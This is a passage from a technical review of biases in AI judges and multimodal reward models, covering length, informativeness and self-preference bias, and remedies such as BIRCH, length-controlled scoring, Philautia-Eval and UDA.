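Reweighting improved all nine results, though several gains were small, such as 0.6 points on MM-Vet for POVID and 0.04 on MMHal-V for VLFeedback. Selection with the standard models trained on POVID and RLHF-V did worse than no selection in three of six cases, which never happened with the reweighted versions.

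This evidence is weaker because GPT-4o was the judge. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GPT-4o did little better with the image than without it, so some of the improvement could reflect wording that GPT-4o scores highly rather than better use of the image. Human ratings of the same chosen responses would help settle this.

### Repairing the data instead

Developers can also try to remove the clues before training. In many datasets the better responses come from stronger models, so a reward model can learn to recognise a model's style. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has one model write all the candidate responses to a prompt, which makes style a weaker clue to quality.

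GPT-5.2 scores the candidates against a reference answer, first together and then one at a time. The pipeline keeps a pair only if the same response scores higher in both rounds. If all the candidates are good, the same model writes worse ones from a noisy version of the image. If all are poor, a different model writes a better one using the reference answer, which brings back some of the link between style and quality.

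The team also cleaned five existing datasets, including POVID and VLFeedback. A group of reward models votes on each pair, and the pipeline flips the labels that the vote contradicts most strongly. The team's own reward model then checks every pair. If its preference differs from the label, several vision-language models judge the pair in both orders, and the pipeline follows the majority.

| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy over three benchmarks |
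|---|---|---|
| New data only | 470,000 | 79.4% |
| New data and uncleaned datasets | 942,000 | 75.5% |
| New data and cleaned datasets | 929,000 | 80.5% |

Adding the existing datasets without cleaning them lowered accuracy by almost four points, and even after cleaning they raised it by only about one point over the new data alone.

Cleaning labels wouldn't remove the shortcut in POVID, because its labels are mostly right. A reward model that has learned the shortcut agrees with those labels, so a check for agreement keeps the pairs. Reweighting can reduce the influence of a correctly labelled pair with an obvious clue, but it can't repair a wrong label. A developer could therefore clean the labels first and then reweight, which would also reduce the risk of giving extra weight to errors.

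No direct comparison of the two approaches is available. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues cite the finding that reward models learn the traces of inserted errors, but they tested neither reweighting nor a text-only model trained on their new data. If a text-only model were about as accurate on the new data as on the original datasets, that would mean the wording still contains strong clues, though some of them could be legitimate evidence, such as faulty reasoning.

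### Evidence from newer models

No independent group appears to have tested the reweighting method on newer models, though the failure it addresses recurs in them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, whose default model is Qwen3-VL-8B, trained a reward model on 50,000 pairs from the MM-RLHF dataset. It scored 94.7% on that dataset's benchmark but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench. A model trained on the same number of their own pairs scored 77.1% and 75.9%. The MM-RLHF benchmark has only 170 examples, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The researchers attribute such failures to textual style, though this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

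Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer case in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They kept Qwen3-VL unchanged and trained only a small scoring layer on its internal states. When they used human captions as the preferred responses and a model's captions of the same images as the rejected ones, the resulting grader scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. It also chose captions with more hallucinations in every best-of-N test. The two kinds of caption differed in author, length and style as well as accuracy, so the layer could have learned any of these differences.

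In a related test, the rejected caption described a different image. The grader reached 99% accuracy in training but scored below the untrained model on the benchmark. Li, Fan and colleagues again blame length and style. Their theoretical analysis also supports another possible reason, which is that a grader can pass this test by checking whether a caption is about the right subject, without learning to check its details.

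Their solution is to change one fact in a caption and keep the rest the same. For example, a red fence beside two brown horses becomes a blue fence. Like POVID, this method inserts an error into a correct description, but it swaps the word with a simple program instead of a model, so the edit doesn't introduce a model's writing style. The program can build 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds. With 15,000 pairs, training on these and similar edits gave accuracy two to five points higher than training on RLAIF-V, depending on the benchmark and the model.

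Swapping words to create false captions can also introduce text-only shortcuts. If a program changes "yellow banana" to "blue banana", a model can guess which caption is false without seeing the image. Training a text-only version of the reward model on the edited captions would show how often this happens.

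## Length and informativeness

A grader can judge an answer by its length and detail without checking the image. Favouring longer, more detailed answers is a bias only where the grader does so more than people do, and people's own preference can be considerable. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, people favoured the longer answer slightly more than the automated judges did.

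### Measuring bias against people's choices

Zou and colleagues measure both biases by splitting preference pairs according to what people chose:

length bias = accuracy where people preferred the longer answer − accuracy where they preferred the shorter one,

informativeness bias = accuracy where people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy where they preferred the less informative one.

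An answer is more informative the more it adds to a minimal reply, such as explanations, facts or examples, whether or not they are true. A judge's informativeness bias is its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the less informative one. A judge that is equally accurate in both groups scores zero, and one that always picks the more informative answer scores 100 points. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) measured length bias the same way in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* and found a bias of 33 points for GPT-4 and 43 for GPT-3.5 on pairs of chatbot conversations.

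The two biases usually favour the same answer, because more detail takes more words. Changing the length of the park-bench answers separates them:

| Version of the pair | Judge that follows length | Judge that follows informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Short honest answer, long answer with the invented name | Invented name | Invented name |
| Honest answer padded to the same length | No preference | Invented name |
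| Honest answer padded, invented name cut to two words | Honest answer | Invented name |

The padding should only repeat that the name is not visible. If it described the bench and the trees, it would make the honest answer more informative as well as longer.

### A gap of 59 points

On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of the other pairs. The table also shows results for four other judges. All five models now have successors.

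| Judge | Accuracy, more informative answer preferred | Accuracy, less informative answer preferred | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 19.3 |

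The benchmark's composition hides most of this fault. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy is

0.68 × 85.3% + 0.32 × 26.3% = 66.4%.

With an even mix of the two kinds of pair, it would be

0.50 × 85.3% + 0.50 × 26.3% = 55.8%.

Zou and colleagues argue that the even mix better reflects how well the judges perform, but that depends on how a judge is used. A developer whose own pairs have a 68/32 mix will see about 66% agreement. But training a model against the judge can change the mix, because the model can learn to add false details, which produces more of the pairs that the judge gets wrong.

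The 66% is also lower than the 68% a judge would score on this benchmark by always picking the more informative answer. With the standard prompt, none of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested beat that score. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.6%.

The accuracy gap also grows when a judge is bad at telling the answers apart, so it does not measure only excess preference for detail. Suppose a judge picks the more informative answer on a random 68% of pairs, as often as people do. Its accuracy would be 68% on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and 32% on the rest, a gap of 36 points, even though it favours detail no more often than people do.

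Evaluators can therefore check how often a judge picks the more informative answer. For GPT-4o, this is 0.68 × 85.3% + 0.32 × 73.7%, or about 82%, compared with 68% for people and 66% for Phi-4-multimodal. GPT-4o clearly picks the more informative answer too often, while Phi-4's gap of 29.5 points could come from poor judgment alone.

### Making the answers equally long

To check whether length explains the gap, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or padding its content, with instructions to add no new information. They then kept only the pairs whose lengths differed by at most about five words.

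| Judge | Informativeness bias, original lengths | Informativeness bias, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 |

Padding the shorter answers left between 61% and 83% of the gap, and the results on VL-RewardBench fall in the same range. The biases toward length and informativeness are therefore distinct, but the remaining gap may exaggerate the bias toward informativeness. The padded answer is usually the less informative one, and padding also makes it worse to read. A judge that penalises repetition would reject it more often, which looks the same as favouring information. New human labels for the padded pairs would show whether people still preferred the same answers.

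Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that a GPT-4 judge rewards content more than word count. A GPT-4 answer repeated three times in a row won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Asking GPT-4 for more detailed answers raised their win rate, and asking for concise ones lowered it. They describe perceived quality as the sum of *desirability*, which includes correctness and consistency, and *information mass*, the amount of information. But a judge that can't check an answer will also count false details as information.

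### Right answer, wrong verdict

Zou and colleagues also found that judges often choose the false answer to a question they can answer correctly. They give examples but do not report how often this happens. In one example, GPT-4o gave the correct heading when asked directly what is written at the top of the left page of an open book. When judging answers to the same question, it preferred a long answer that placed this heading on the right page, and it wrote in its explanation that the heading was on the right.

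GPT-4o had adopted a false claim from the answer it was grading, which looks like the response anchoring found with edited answers. Such anchoring is hard to separate from informativeness bias, because a more detailed answer also contains more claims for the judge to adopt. Without the image, the judges' informativeness bias grew by up to 18.6 points.

### How reliable are the labels?

These results depend on two sets of labels, and both have weaknesses. GPT-4o chose the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. Its prompt lists conciseness as part of informativeness, which conflicts with going beyond a minimal reply. These labels may therefore partly reflect GPT-4o's text-only preferences, which would inflate its own score as a judge.

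Zou and colleagues compared the labels with human ones on 100 pairs from each benchmark. The labels matched on 91% and 94% of pairs, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.88, but the human annotators used the same rubric as GPT-4o. Still, labelling errors are unlikely to explain the main result. If 9% of the labels on MLLM-as-a-Judge were wrong, and all the errors made GPT-4o look more biased, its gap would still be about 38 points. Judges from other developers also have large gaps.

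The second problem is that the researchers corrected human preference labels they considered wrong, without reporting how many they changed. In one case, annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags to one that said there were too many to count, although the image showed far more than 27. The correction is reasonable, but it probably moves the pair into the group where people preferred the less informative answer. A judge that chose "27 flags" would then be marked wrong instead of right. If most corrections were of this kind, they would widen the gap. Publishing the results with both the original and the corrected labels would show how much the corrections affected it.

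### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues' remedy, BIRCH, gives the judge a reference to compare the answers with. The judge writes this reference itself, so the method needs no training:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image. It corrects errors, removes unsupported claims and notes why it removed them.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into a single reference, keeping the valid details from both.
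3. In a second call, it compares the original answers with this reference and picks the better one.

In one example, the judge changes an answer's identification of an aircraft from "a Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model can't be confirmed. In the park-bench case, the reference should state that no name is visible on the bench, so the invented inscription would contradict it.

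A simpler method is to have the judge answer the question without seeing the candidates, then use its answer as the reference. This worked well in Zheng and colleagues' test on mathematics questions, where solutions can be checked against a single right answer. But an answer about an image can include many valid details that the reference omits, and a judge may treat them as errors. One question was about the make of a car. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reference identified it only as a Volkswagen, so the judge rejected the answer people preferred, which added that the car was probably electric or hybrid. The image showed a charging cable plugged into the car. With BIRCH, the reference included this detail, and the judge chose the answer people preferred.

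The results for GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge show the difference:

| Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, more informative answer preferred | Accuracy, less informative answer preferred | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Plain reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 |

The plain reference gained 5.5 points on the smaller group of pairs but lost 4.6 on the larger one, so overall accuracy fell. It helped some other judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 67.6% to 69.2%. BIRCH improved both groups and raised accuracy for all eight judges on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. Its gains were generally larger for models with better vision. Extra computation alone does not explain these gains, because the plain reference also requires a second call, as does a third method in which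 the judge first captions the image.

The second call roughly doubles the time per pair, from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on one graphics processor. Much of the bias also remains. With BIRCH, GPT-4o still has a gap of 44.8 points and is wrong on more than half of the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer. It picks the more informative answer about 79% of the time, down from 82%, so most of the improvement comes from choosing better on individual pairs.

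BIRCH can fail in either of its two calls. In one case, a chart showed 5,200 million likes, but the reference kept a candidate's false figure of 5.2 million, and the judge relied on it. The prompt for the second call describes the reference as reliable and accurate, which makes the judge less likely to depart from it. In another case, the reference was sound, but the judge still chose the more detailed answer.

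### Length-controlled scoring

BIRCH tries to improve individual verdicts, while an older approach keeps the verdicts and removes the effect of length from a model's average score. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* for AlpacaEval, a text benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. AlpacaEval's designers had originally left length uncontrolled because people showed a similar preference for longer answers, but this meant developers could raise their scores by making their models more verbose.

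The method fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that the model beats the baseline = model term + instruction term + φ × tanh(d / s).

Here d is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect, estimated separately for each model. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra word matters less as the difference grows. To get the length-controlled win rate, the evaluator sets the last term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

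Suppose a model is as good as the baseline, but its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and φ is 1.5. The length term is 1.5 × 0.76 = 1.14, so the model wins about 76% of the comparisons. With that term set to zero, its win rate is 50%.

The baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Length control narrowed this range to 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for that improvement is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

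The method assumes that answers should be compared at equal length, and that a regression fitted to answers of different lengths can predict the judge's verdicts at equal length. It also removes the judge's entire length effect, including the part that people share. To remove only the excess, an evaluator would need human verdicts on the same pairs and could then subtract the human length effect from the judge's.

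Length control does not address false detail either. If the two park-bench answers are equally long, the length term is already zero, and the answer with the invented name still wins. Hu, Song and colleagues replaced the regression with a comparison between each answer and a reference answer from the same length range. This avoids extrapolation but still does not correct for false detail.

Length bias doesn't always change how a judge ranks models. The speech judges in *AudioJudge* (2025) preferred the longer of two spoken responses that people had rated equal. Their model rankings still had a correlation above 0.9 with human rankings, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias did not favour particular models.

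### Overcorrection and new biases

Newer judges do not all favour length. Soumik (2026), in a different *Judging the Judges* from the one by Shi and colleagues, gave five judges 50 pairs of text answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long but had the same content. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter one:

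| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, the two negative scores may not differ from zero. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o neither favored nor penalized padding, which is consistent with the finding that it prefers longer answers about images largely because they are more detailed, although the tasks differ.

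The multimodal evidence on length itself is harder to interpret. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, report that length bias persists in judges of answers about images, including GPT models. Each of their hardest pairs contains a correct answer with no reasoning and a long but wrong chain of reasoning. They built these pairs from questions that every model they sampled answered incorrectly, so a judge may choose the long answer because it can't solve the problem either.

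Some reward models are now biased toward shorter answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five text reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and two correct ones, one short (171 words on average) and one verbose (477). An older model picked the correct answer much more often when it was verbose. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, did worse with the verbose version and sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer.

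Fein and colleagues reduced both errors by finding the direction in the model's internal state that separates verbose correct answers from concise ones, and removing it before the model computes its score. They wanted to keep length from affecting the choice between a correct and an incorrect answer, which is a more precise goal than requiring no correlation between length and score.

Reducing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty neither raised confidence nor lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest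 that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

They also retested a published method that estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it from the reward. With all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt on AlpacaEval, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so a developer who checked only the pooled correlation would miss the new bias.

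Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none gave enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select or train responses, then measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. For answers about images, developers should also count false visual details, since even a short answer can contain an invented name.

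## Preference for a judge's own or related models

A judge can also favour a response because of which model wrote it, even when the prompt doesn't name that model. A judge shows *self-preference* when it scores its own model's outputs higher than their quality warrants. Judges can also overrate outputs from related models, such as those from the same developer or built on the same language model.

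In *MM-JudgeBias*, three models tended to give their own responses higher average scores, but averages alone can't show whether those responses were better.

### Separating bias from quality

Suppose models X and Y each write captions for the same images, and each then scores both sets of captions out of 10:

| | X's captions | Y's captions | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 8 | 6 | 7 |
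| Judge Y | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Average received | 7 | 5.5 | 6.25 |

X scores its own captions 2 points above Y's, while Y scores its own 1 point below X's, so only X looks biased. But both judges prefer X's captions, which suggests that they are better, and X is the more lenient judge. To remove both effects, an evaluator can work out the score to expect without any bias:

expected score = judge's average + model's average − overall average.

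This gives 7 + 7 − 6.25 = 7.75 for X's score of its own captions and 5.5 + 5.5 − 6.25 = 4.75 for Y's score of its own. Both actual scores are 0.25 higher. This remainder, called the interaction, is the estimate of bias.

With only two judges, the interaction can't show which judge is biased, or whether both are. X might add a point to its own captions while Y is fair, or the reverse, or each might add half a point. With more judges, an evaluator can compare each judge's score for its own model with the scores several other judges give that model.

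*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this preference in text, using judges from four open model families to compare answers from all four. No judge graded its own outputs, so the test measures preference for related models. When different judges were compared on the same family's answers, the Qwen and Yi judges had the same bias of 7.6 percentage points. Qwen answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers gave a gap of 16 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi. That gap also reflects answer quality, and Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

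This calculation measures quality only by the judges' average opinion, so Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts on 248 pairs to their statistical model. The estimated family bias hardly changed. The two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, however, so small differences in quality could still explain some of the estimated bias.

### Checking against people and programs

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used people's choices as the measure of quality. GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred GPT-4's own answer, but on only 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other answer. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

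Ordinary errors can produce a large gap here, as they can with informativeness bias. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 90% of the 2,238 pairs and people chose it in 88%, so GPT-4 favored its own answers by only about 2 percentage points more than people did.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used tasks where a program can check the answer. They asked judges whether outputs met requirements such as "no commas" or passed particular tests of computer code, then counted how often each judge passed outputs that had failed. A judge that passes 20% of the failed outputs from every model, including itself, is lenient but not biased toward its own outputs. A judge that passes 30% of its own failed outputs and 20% of those from unrelated models has a self-preference ratio of 1.5.

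The ratio was clearly above 1 for only two of twelve judges on instructions such as "no commas", but for eight of them on code. It reached 20 for GPT-5 on code, although 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right. When a judge makes so few errors, a modest number of lenient verdicts can produce a very high ratio. The leniency may also have a cause other than a preference for its own text, since a model that misreads a problem while writing code may misread it the same way while grading.

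### Twelve judges of image captions

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference in judges of image captions. Twelve vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human-written reference captions and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

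Their method, Philautia-Eval, separates bias from severity and quality in three steps:

1. It averages each judge's scores for each model's captions, which produces a table of 12 by 12 averages.
2. For each judge, it subtracts the mean of that judge's twelve averages and divides by their standard deviation. This removes differences in how severe judges are and how much of the scale they use.
3. It does the same for each model's twelve results, which removes differences in caption quality.

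The *philautia score* is the result for a judge's own captions. It shows how many standard deviations the judge is above the twelve judges' average opinion of those captions. These are the scores for half of the judges:

| Judge | With reference captions | Without reference captions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
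| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |

All twelve judges scored above zero in both settings. If judges were equally likely to be above or below average on their own captions, all twelve would be above average in only about one in 4,000 tests. The result is therefore strong evidence of some self-preference.

Philautia scores are a poor guide to the size of a judge's self-preference, because they measure its distance from the other judges in standard deviations rather than points. With twelve judges, the highest possible score is about 3.3, reached when one judge disagrees and the other eleven agree exactly. InternVL's score of 3.02 means it was nearly alone in rating its own captions so highly, but it may have rated them only a few points higher than the other judges did. One unusual judge can also change another's score. LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL's captions exceptionally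 low ratings, which increased the standard deviation for those captions. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL's philautia score rises from 0.49 to 0.93.

In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that mistook wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges scored it lower than they usually scored Gemini's captions, but Gemini gave it 100. Gemini may have mistaken the wood for beehives again when it graded the caption. As with the code, a repeated mistake would count as self-preference here.

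### Preference for related models

Four of the twelve models (Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision) use a Qwen language model. Excluding their scores for themselves, these four form twelve pairs of judge and judged model. In nine of those pairs, the judge rated the other model's captions higher than the average judge did.

This is suggestive but weak evidence of family preference. Twelve coin flips would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time. The entries are also not independent. When an outside judge scores one model very harshly, as LLaVA-1.5 did with Qwen2.5-VL, that lowers the model's average and so pushes most other judges' entries for it above zero. However, Koyama and colleagues counted positive entries for all 495 possible groups of four models, and the Qwen group had the second-highest count.

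The cause is easier to guess for the LLaVA family. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models, LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30). LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects its image and language parts, and LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions that a LLaVA-NeXT model wrote. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, and nobody outside OpenAI knows enough about GPT-4o's training data to say why.

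### Combining several judges

Koyama and colleagues propose a weighted average of several judges, which they call POMMS. An earlier version, *MLLM‑as‑a‑Judge Exhibits Self‑Preference Bias*, called it MoMetrics. They add judges one at a time and use a simple regression to fit the weights to human ratings of 26,382 captions from the Nebula dataset, so the remedy needs human labels. The table shows agreement with people on two sets of human-rated captions, measured as Kendall's tau multiplied by 100.

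| Grader | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert | Philautia score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 and Eagle2 | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
| Those three, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |

Koyama and colleagues prefer the five-judge version because its philautia score is closest to zero. They describe its agreement with people as comparable to that of single judges, but on Flickr8k-Expert it is 2.5 points below GPT-4o alone. The three-judge version looks like the better choice, since it matches or beats GPT-4o on both datasets, has less than half of GPT-4o's self-preference, and costs less to run than the five-judge version.

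Averaging scores across judges dilutes any one judge's preference for its own outputs. If one of five equally weighted judges scores its own captions 10 points too high, their average score rises by only 2 points. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families also reduced self-preference, but did not eliminate it, and that accuracy did not fall.

The choice of judges also affects which model wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced across four model families with one in which a judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, and 18.5% of outcomes differed. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore keep both models' families off the panel, or at least give the two families equal weight.

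### Recognition, familiarity and shared training data

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that self-preference was related to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. Wataoka and colleagues note that this work did not compare the judges with people. Pombal and colleagues found the same relation in newer models. They also found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two outputs directly than when they graded one at a time, perhaps because comparison makes a judge's own output easier to spot. These findings do not prove that recognition causes the preference, since a distinctive style could make a judge both more likely to recognise a text and more likely to prefer it.

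Wataoka and colleagues argue instead that judges prefer their own answers because the text is familiar. They measure familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model can easily predict each successive token of a text. Most of the judges they tested favoured low-perplexity answers, several of them more strongly than people did. On average, a model's own answers had lower perplexity for it than other models' answers did. But when perplexity was equal, most judges treated the two about the same, which suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias.

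Awuni and colleagues found that familiarity accounts for much, but not all, of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Judges gave each token in these answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in answers from other families. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated family effect fell by 61% but remained statistically significant. This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because text can be both predictable and good.

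Language offers another test of the familiarity account, since an answer can be unfamiliar to a judge just because of its language. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave judges a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They prompted the judges to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer whether or not it was right.

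Perplexity only partly explains this *language bias*. In a detailed test of M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, the correlation between its preferences and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more inclined to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one, which would not happen if perplexity fully explained the bias. Language added the most explanatory power for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

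Familiarity, at least as measured by perplexity, therefore does not fully explain what judges favour. However, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in the judge's style before measuring perplexity, and errors in that step could exaggerate the importance of language. Judges may also understand Yoruba poorly, which would not explain why they favour their own English text.

Shared training data could lead a judge to prefer related models, because models trained on the same text tend to assign high probability to each other's writing. The LLaVA results are consistent with this, but the related models also share components and design choices that could have the same effect. A developer could isolate the effect of shared data by training two copies of a model, only one of them on the judge's training data, and comparing the judge's scores for each. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores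 ways to reduce the bias through response style and the data used in the later stages of training.

### Adjusting judges towards their consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, try to correct judges without human labels. They had ten models answer 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a text benchmark, and judge one another's answers in pairs. From each judge's verdicts, they calculated an Elo rating for every model, a score that rises with wins and falls with losses. Self-ratings ranged from 38% below the other judges' average for GPT-4o to 90% above it for GLM-4-Flash. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so these percentages depend on the starting value and don't measure differences in quality, but they do show that some judges rated themselves lower than the other judges did.

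After a comparison, the ordinary Elo rule changes a model's rating by

K × (result − expected result),

where K is a fixed step size and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. UDA replaces K and the result with values from a small neural network. The network looks at how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. If the winning answer closely resembles the judge's own, for example, it could use a smaller step or treat the win as 0.6 instead of 1. Training adjusts the network so that each judge's ratings move towards the average of all the judges' ordinary ratings.

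On 100 new prompts, UDA reduced the spread between judges' ratings by 63% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges' ordinary ratings had a correlation of 0.89. An evaluator who can run all ten judges would therefore do better to average their ratings. UDA is more useful for correcting a single judge without running the other nine.

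Like a majority vote, consensus helps only where the judges' biases differ. Suppose people would rate the honest answer to the park-bench question 7 and the invented name 5. Four judges also give the honest answer 7, but three of them reward the invented detail:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the invented name | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Bias | +4 | +3 | +3 | 0 | +2.5 |

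The invented name has the higher average score, 7.5 to 7. Moving all four judges to the average would make them agree perfectly, but it would also make the only correct judge wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, moving judges towards their average can't increase the total size of their biases. But it can't reduce the total either when all the biases are in the same direction, as in this example, where the total is 10 points before and after.

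Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and judges often share biases, such as the bias towards detail. Philautia-Eval can't detect a shared bias, because it also uses the judges' average opinion as its measure of quality. Only outside evidence, such as human labels, can distinguish a shared bias from real quality.

One UDA experiment shows that judges can agree more with each other while becoming less accurate. Retraining the network without any information about the judge's own answer reduced the spread between judges slightly more, by 66% instead of 63%. But the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, below the 0.65 that the judges had reached with no correction.

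## Graders of generated images and the effects of optimising against them

The graders covered so far mostly score text, even when the text describes an image. When the output is itself an image, the grader has more to check. For the prompt "two red bicycles leaning against a park bench", it has to count the bicycles and check their colour and position. It should also notice faults the prompt doesn't mention, such as a bent wheel or a third pedal. If a prompt asks for something harmful, the grader should mark down even an image that follows it perfectly. When all these checks are combined into one score, a high mark for vivid colours can offset a low mark for a missing bicycle.

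### The main types of grader

- *CLIP-based scorers* use CLIP, a model from 2021 that turns images and captions into vectors and places matching ones close together. The score is the similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's.
- *Reward models trained on human choices* learn from people's preferences between images. HPSv2 and PickScore start from CLIP, while newer ones such as HPSv3 and UnifiedReward start from a vision-language model.
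- *Prompted judges* are general vision-language models that receive the prompt, the image and a rubric.

CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a text, so it misses the end of a long prompt. Li, Fan and colleagues compared its scores for 22,000 long captions with its scores for copies containing altered facts. In 43% of cases, the alteration came after the 77-token limit, so the two scores were identical.

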